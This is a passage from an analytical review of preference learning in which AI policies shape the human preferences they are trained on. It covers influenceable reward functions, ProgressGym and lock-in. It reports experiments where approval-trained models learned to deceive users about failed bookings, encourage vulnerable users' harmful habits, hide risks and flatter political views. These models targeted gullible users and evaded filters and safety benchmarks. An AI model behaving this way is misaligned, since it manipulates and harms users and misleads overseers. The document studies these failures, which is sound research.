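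Other experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw the more direct kind of training fail to carry over. Their result supports training on explanations as well as verdicts, but it doesn't show that a model will reliably follow a new principle in every situation where it should.

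Training can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code later said that AI should enslave humans. The shop's risks are more modest. A model trained on the 14-day rule might still give 30 days when a customer asks about a gift, or might start shortening warranties as well. After training, the shop should test refund questions phrased in unfamiliar ways and questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

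### Who interprets the text, and who changes it

With a written standard, some of the disagreement over which response is better becomes disagreement over what the standard means. The two people who checked Yu and colleagues' rankings agreed on 89% of them, but they accepted most rankings, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. If both were equally strict, each rejected only about 63% of the rankings the other rejected. The team kept only the rankings that both accepted, which left out many of the cases where the principle was hard to apply. It also found that judges did better with principles that state clear priorities and structured rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the Model Spec's five values often conflict. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult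 cases.

Someone also has to decide when to change the text. If customers tire of a chatty tone, a rule requiring that tone will keep rewarding it until the developer notices and edits the rule. The developer may also make a change that people don't want.

The reply is that people can see such a change and argue with it. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Spec and found that OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, under the heading of style. He thinks these were never matters of style and that removing them was a mistake. Nobody could object so specifically to a shift hidden in a million comparisons. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* adds that a published text lets outsiders tell whether the company intended a particular response.

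This reply works only if the developer trains on the text it publishes. It also leaves out the judge, the model that scores responses against the standard. If the developer replaces the judge, the reward can change even if the text stays the same, and outsiders could not detect the change by comparing published versions. The developer can catch it by having the old and new judges score the same set of responses before using the new one to train a policy.

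## When the trained model changes the preferences it is trained to follow

If people grow fonder of emoji lists because a model keeps writing them, the methods described so far will track the change. New comparisons will favour the lists. Discounting old judgements, which gives present preferences priority over past ones, will make the reward model catch up sooner. A developer who edits a written standard to match users' tastes will include the new preference. Each round then trains the policy on preferences that earlier rounds helped to create, and the developer has to decide whether those preferences should count.

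### A reward function that the system can alter

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Their version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects how the person judges things: preferences, beliefs, even mood. The transition rule becomes

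$$T(s_{t+1},\,\theta_{t+1}\;|\;s_t,\,\theta_t,\,a_t)$$

so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores every action, including actions taken while the person is in some other cognitive state. This makes it possible to ask what someone thinks today about being shown something next month, after their views have changed.

Their main example concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. The two Bobs score the actions as follows:

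| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and the system runs for ten days. The total reward depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Plan | Natural Bob | Believing Bob | Whoever Bob is that day | Whoever Bob is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for ten days | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | 100 |
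| Show theories for ten days | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

A system scored by Bob's final preferences does best by making him a believer, even over a single day, when it would earn 100 instead of 10. Scoring each day by that day's preferences leads to the same plan if the system plans over three or more days, because later rewards soon outweigh the loss of 100 on the first day. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

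Natural Bob's score could be made more negative than −100 to reflect all the days he stands to lose, but believing Bob could then raise his own scores for the same reason, and the two could keep doing this forever.

We also can't tell from the scores alone whether the influence is bad. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants nudges in future, even for times when she is tired. The scores are exactly the same as in Bob's example, so a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories.

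### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The third column shows the system's best action when Bob starts in his natural state and at least three days remain.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best action for Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Show | Favours changing people so that they give higher scores |
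| Final | The person's at the end | Show | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Do nothing | Holds people to views they may have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter their course | Do nothing | Often leaves the system almost nothing to do |
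| Myopic | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses harms that build up slowly |
| Privileged | One set that the developer selects | Depends on the set | Someone has to select it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may come out worse than if the system did nothing | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Using the initial preferences can still give a system an incentive to influence people. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but the life would make him miserable and he would come to hate it. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet, even after he wants to stop. Systems that use the natural-shifts and myopic objectives make the same mistake.

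Looking only one step ahead also favors clickbait, which gets a better reaction now but reduces trust later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. But a longer horizon can introduce another problem, because it also gives a system time to learn slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit in users.

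The real-time objective can even favor influencing a person when every version of that person would prefer the system to do nothing. Suppose that at each step, someone in their original state gives 5 points if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences them, while in their influenced state they give 25 and 20. Both versions prefer the system to do nothing. Yet over ten steps, the real-time total is 185 for influencing the person until the last step and 50 for doing nothing, only because the influenced person gives higher scores to everything.

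This matters more for thumbs ratings than for comparisons, because a general rise in generosity cancels out when a person compares two responses. The rise in standards on Chatbot Arena also cancelled out. For the same reason, comparisons can show that a person now ranks two responses differently, but not whether the person is better off before or after the change.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Their examples are tiny and they assume the system knows every reward function exactly, so the results don't establish how often such influence happens. Even so, the examples show that measuring people's preferences better wouldn't be enough to settle what a system should do. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of which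 self to serve, and an AI system might too.

### Why retraining may not help

Retraining on fresh judgements corrects an outdated reward model, but not a preference that the policy has created, because people now sincerely report that preference. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob, who would ask for more of the same once he was a believer.

A small calculation shows how this could happen over several rounds. Take the earlier choice between honest criticism and flattery, with a reference model that writes each half of the time and β at 0.25. If people saw equal amounts of both, they would slightly prefer honesty, by 0.1. But they also get used to what they see, so that the gap in favour of flattery is

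$$-0.1 + 2\,(f - 0.5)$$

where f is the share of flattering answers in the previous round. In every round, the developer measures this gap perfectly and trains a new policy from the original model.

| Flattering answers at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 23% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 69% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 96% |

The tipping point is at about 60%. A flawed reward in a single earlier release could be enough to push a developer past it, after which accurate labels make things worse. Both loops also end up looking successful. In one, people choose the honest answer about 74% of the time, and in the other they choose the flattering one about 69% of the time. (The effect of exposure here is invented and very strong. At half the strength, both loops would end with mostly honest answers.)

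Restarting from the original model doesn't help in this case, because it resets the policy but doesn't undo the changes in people's preferences. Restarting worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, but those used a fixed judge.

### Training on approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a policy learns when its reward is users' approval. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had already had safety training. In each round it talked with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations became thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down examples. The team then trained the policy with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single responses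 marked good or bad instead of pairs.

There were four kinds of conversation, and the policy learned something harmful in each:

- Users with a problem such as gambling or drug use asked a therapy chatbot for support. The policy learned to encourage the habit.
- Users wanted to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool always failed. The policy learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it.
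- Users were unsure whether to try something risky. The policy learned to leave out the dangers, and users took the risk more often.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The policy learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew stronger. The team found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

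At first every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value being told a hard truth. The team therefore made only some users easy to influence, and gave the policy some notes on each user's character. Even when just 2% of users were easy to influence, the policy learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

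The formula for the best policy helps explain why the other 98% offered so little protection. It applies to each prompt separately, and the notes were part of the prompt, so other users' reactions don't affect which reply to a gullible user scores highest. The rarity of gullible users can slow the learning, but it doesn't change which reply the model is trained towards.

Even when the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the policy learned to use the colour to tell the groups apart. When both kinds of user started with the same message, so that the policy had to tell them apart from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

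### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but training on the remaining borderline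 ones still made the policy harmful.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they no longer differed from the original model's. Safety training improved the scores without making the therapy replies much safer, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the training had worked. When the team had one of the models write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

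These experiments are good evidence that training on approval can lead a policy to treat vulnerable users differently, and that average scores can hide this, but weaker evidence about how often it would happen in a real product. No real people took part, and some settings are contrived. The booking tool never works, and users who take a risk tend to enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards.

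The team calls this behaviour feedback gaming because the policy mostly exploited weaknesses in how users gave ratings and did not change what they wanted, so it differs slightly from preference influence. A user who gives a thumbs-up for a booking that doesn't exist still wants a real one, and will eventually find out that it was never made. The policy came closest to real influence in the conversations about risky choices, where it changed what people did and how they felt about it.

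Research with people supports parts of this account. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, flattering answers changed people's views and earned their approval. But that team didn't train a model on the participants' reactions, which would have completed the loop.

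### Nine centuries of changing values

A model may take far longer to influence a whole society than any experiment can last. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used historical texts in *ProgressGym* to imitate such a long period. They worry that models trained on today's judgements will reinforce today's moral mistakes, much as a model trained in an earlier century might have reinforced support for slavery.

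The team collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each century, they further trained an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on that century's texts, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They then asked each model 5,104 questions about moral choices and world views and summarized its answers as 19 numbers.

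The stand-in for people changes with each century, and the AI system has to deal with this in three tasks:

- **Following**: the system learns from the current century's preferences, and its score depends on how closely its profile matches that century's.
- **Predicting**: the system gets the same data, but matching later centuries counts for more.
- **Co-evolving**: the system also changes the people. The program trains the human stand-in on the system's outputs as well as moving it towards the next century, and the score depends on how far the stand-in has come along the path that history took.

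The simplest method retrains the system on each new century's preferences. The alternative extends the trend in the labels. Qiu and colleagues define the next label for a pair of responses as twice the latest label minus the one before it. If people chose the second response in one century (−1) and the first in the next (+1), the next two labels would be 3 and 5. Two steps ahead, a pair on which opinion has just reversed therefore counts five times as much as one on which it stayed the same.

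| Method | Following | Predicting | Co-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with RLHF | 4.3 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
| Extending the trend two steps, with RLHF | 6.8 | 29.5 | failed |
| Retraining, with DPO | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extending the trend two steps, with DPO | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

For the first two tasks, the table gives the result from the better of two starting points. Each score for following is the sum of the similarities for each century, so it can't exceed 9. In the run marked as failed, training broke the model's ability to follow instructions.

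Extending the trend didn't clearly help predict values. With DPO, plain retraining was slightly better even on the prediction task. With RLHF, the trend method was better at both following and predicting values. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it did better at following, which needs no foresight, because its training was more stable. In the co-evolving task, the best two results were nearly equal.

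The scores are probably also noisy. By the published definition, a simpler version that looks one step ahead repeats the latest labels, so it should score the same as plain retraining. It nearly did with DPO, but in one RLHF run it scored 0.6 for following, while plain retraining scored 3.6. If the software matched the definition, all of that difference is due to chance.

Comparing the two starting points gives a little more evidence on whether to restart each round. With RLHF, restarting from the original model did better than continuing from the previous century's model in five of six comparisons, in line with Wolf and colleagues' result. With DPO, continuing did slightly better in all six. This fits the idea that continuing is risky mainly when a round may have damaged the policy.

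Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They acknowledge that their models only partly reflect how values changed, and that the texts come from a narrow range of cultures. Llama 3 had also been trained on modern text before it was trained on text from the 13th century, and another language model had put the old texts into modern English, so the models meant to represent medieval people were probably rather modern. The team says it makes no assumption about the direction of progress, but two of the tasks are scored by closeness to whatever people came to believe later, even if society had become crueller.

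Extending trends is also risky in a live system. If the model itself caused a change in opinion, the method would treat that change as a trend and push people further in the same direction.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) concerns beliefs, and asks when a group of people and an AI that learn from one another will get stuck on a false one. It defines lock-in as a belief becoming entrenched for good. In its model, each agent treats what it hears from others as evidence, with a weight that depends on trust. The outcome depends on

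$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

where N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between people and the AI. In 15 simulations at each setting, a value of 0.9 led the group towards the truth. At 1.0 the group still moved towards the truth but became too confident. At 1.1 every simulation settled on something false.

The threshold is 1 for roughly the same reason that an echo fades only if each repeat is quieter than the last. A person tells the AI what they think, the AI passes it on, and people take it as fresh evidence for what they already believed. If each trip returns 0.9 times the evidence that went into it, the repeats shrink and the total approaches ten times the original. If each trip returns 1.1 times as much, the total grows without limit and eventually outweighs anything new that people learn about the world, including evidence that they were wrong.

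Taken literally, the formula implies that a chatbot with a million users would reach the threshold if the two trust values were only about 0.001 each. But this assumes that the AI's trust in each person stays the same however many users there are, so that a million people repeating one another count as a million pieces of evidence. A trained model might be closer to an average of its users, in which case each person's weight would shrink as the number of users grew, and people would have to trust the AI almost completely to reach the threshold. Finding out which version better describes real training would require empirical evidence.

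The work proposes a loss of diversity within the group as a measurable sign of lock-in, but it is hard to show what caused the loss. If conversations with a chatbot become more alike after a new version comes out, the new version may have narrowed people's ideas, attracted users with similar jobs, or been better at one popular task. People may also have picked up its wording without changing their minds. A group that is learning the truth becomes less diverse too, as the simulations at 0.9 illustrate. Stronger evidence would come from giving different versions to randomly chosen groups and checking whether views within each group, expressed away from the chatbot, become more alike.

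### Present preferences or endorsed ones

Some people hold that a system should follow whatever people now prefer, partly out of respect. Adults change their minds because of influences such as advertising, friends and books, and others don't usually ask where a new taste came from before taking it seriously. Overruling Diana when she says she wants to be left alone is paternalistic, even if she would thank the trainer afterwards. Present preferences are also the only ones a developer can ask about directly. Any other standard gives someone, most likely the developer, the power to decide which of a person's wishes are real.

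Others hold that a change should count only if people would endorse it on reflection. Otherwise a system can succeed by making people easier to please, and Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories would count as evidence that the system served him well. One well-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a developer could ever measure this. Measuring it would require either correcting people's answers for every bias, which needs a complete theory of human error, or putting people in a state of perfect information and calm that nobody reaches.

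A training loop would need to measure different things under the two views. To follow present preferences, a developer needs recent judgements from a fair sample of users, including new judgements of old pairs to detect drift. The developer doesn't need to know why anyone changed their mind. Most of the loops described so far could collect these judgements with modest changes.

To count only endorsed changes, the developer must first separate the changes that the model caused from those that would have happened anyway, which requires a randomly chosen comparison group. If exposure to the model raised the share of people who choose the emoji list from 50% to 55%, the developer would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A developer can maintain a comparison group for a few weeks, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues showed when they asked ChatGPT users to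 stop using it. Maintaining one for years would be harder, because people who never use a chatbot still read, hear and work with people who do.

The developer then has to find out whether people endorse the change. Asking them whether they are glad of it is a poor test, because Bob the believer will say that he is. It would help to ask people at the start which changes they would welcome, and later to show them how their answers have changed, explain what the model had been doing, and ask again. The model shouldn't give this explanation itself. Even then, the process falls well short of ideal reflection.

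One compromise, based on ParetoUD, is to reward influence that people approve of both before and after it happens. For example, a developer can safely reward a model for teaching statistics to someone who wants to learn it and is glad afterwards to have done so. Where the earlier and later views disagree, as with Bob and Diana, the developer could keep the new judgements out of the reward until someone has looked at why they changed. That would slow the training loop, and some people would meanwhile keep getting answers they no longer want.
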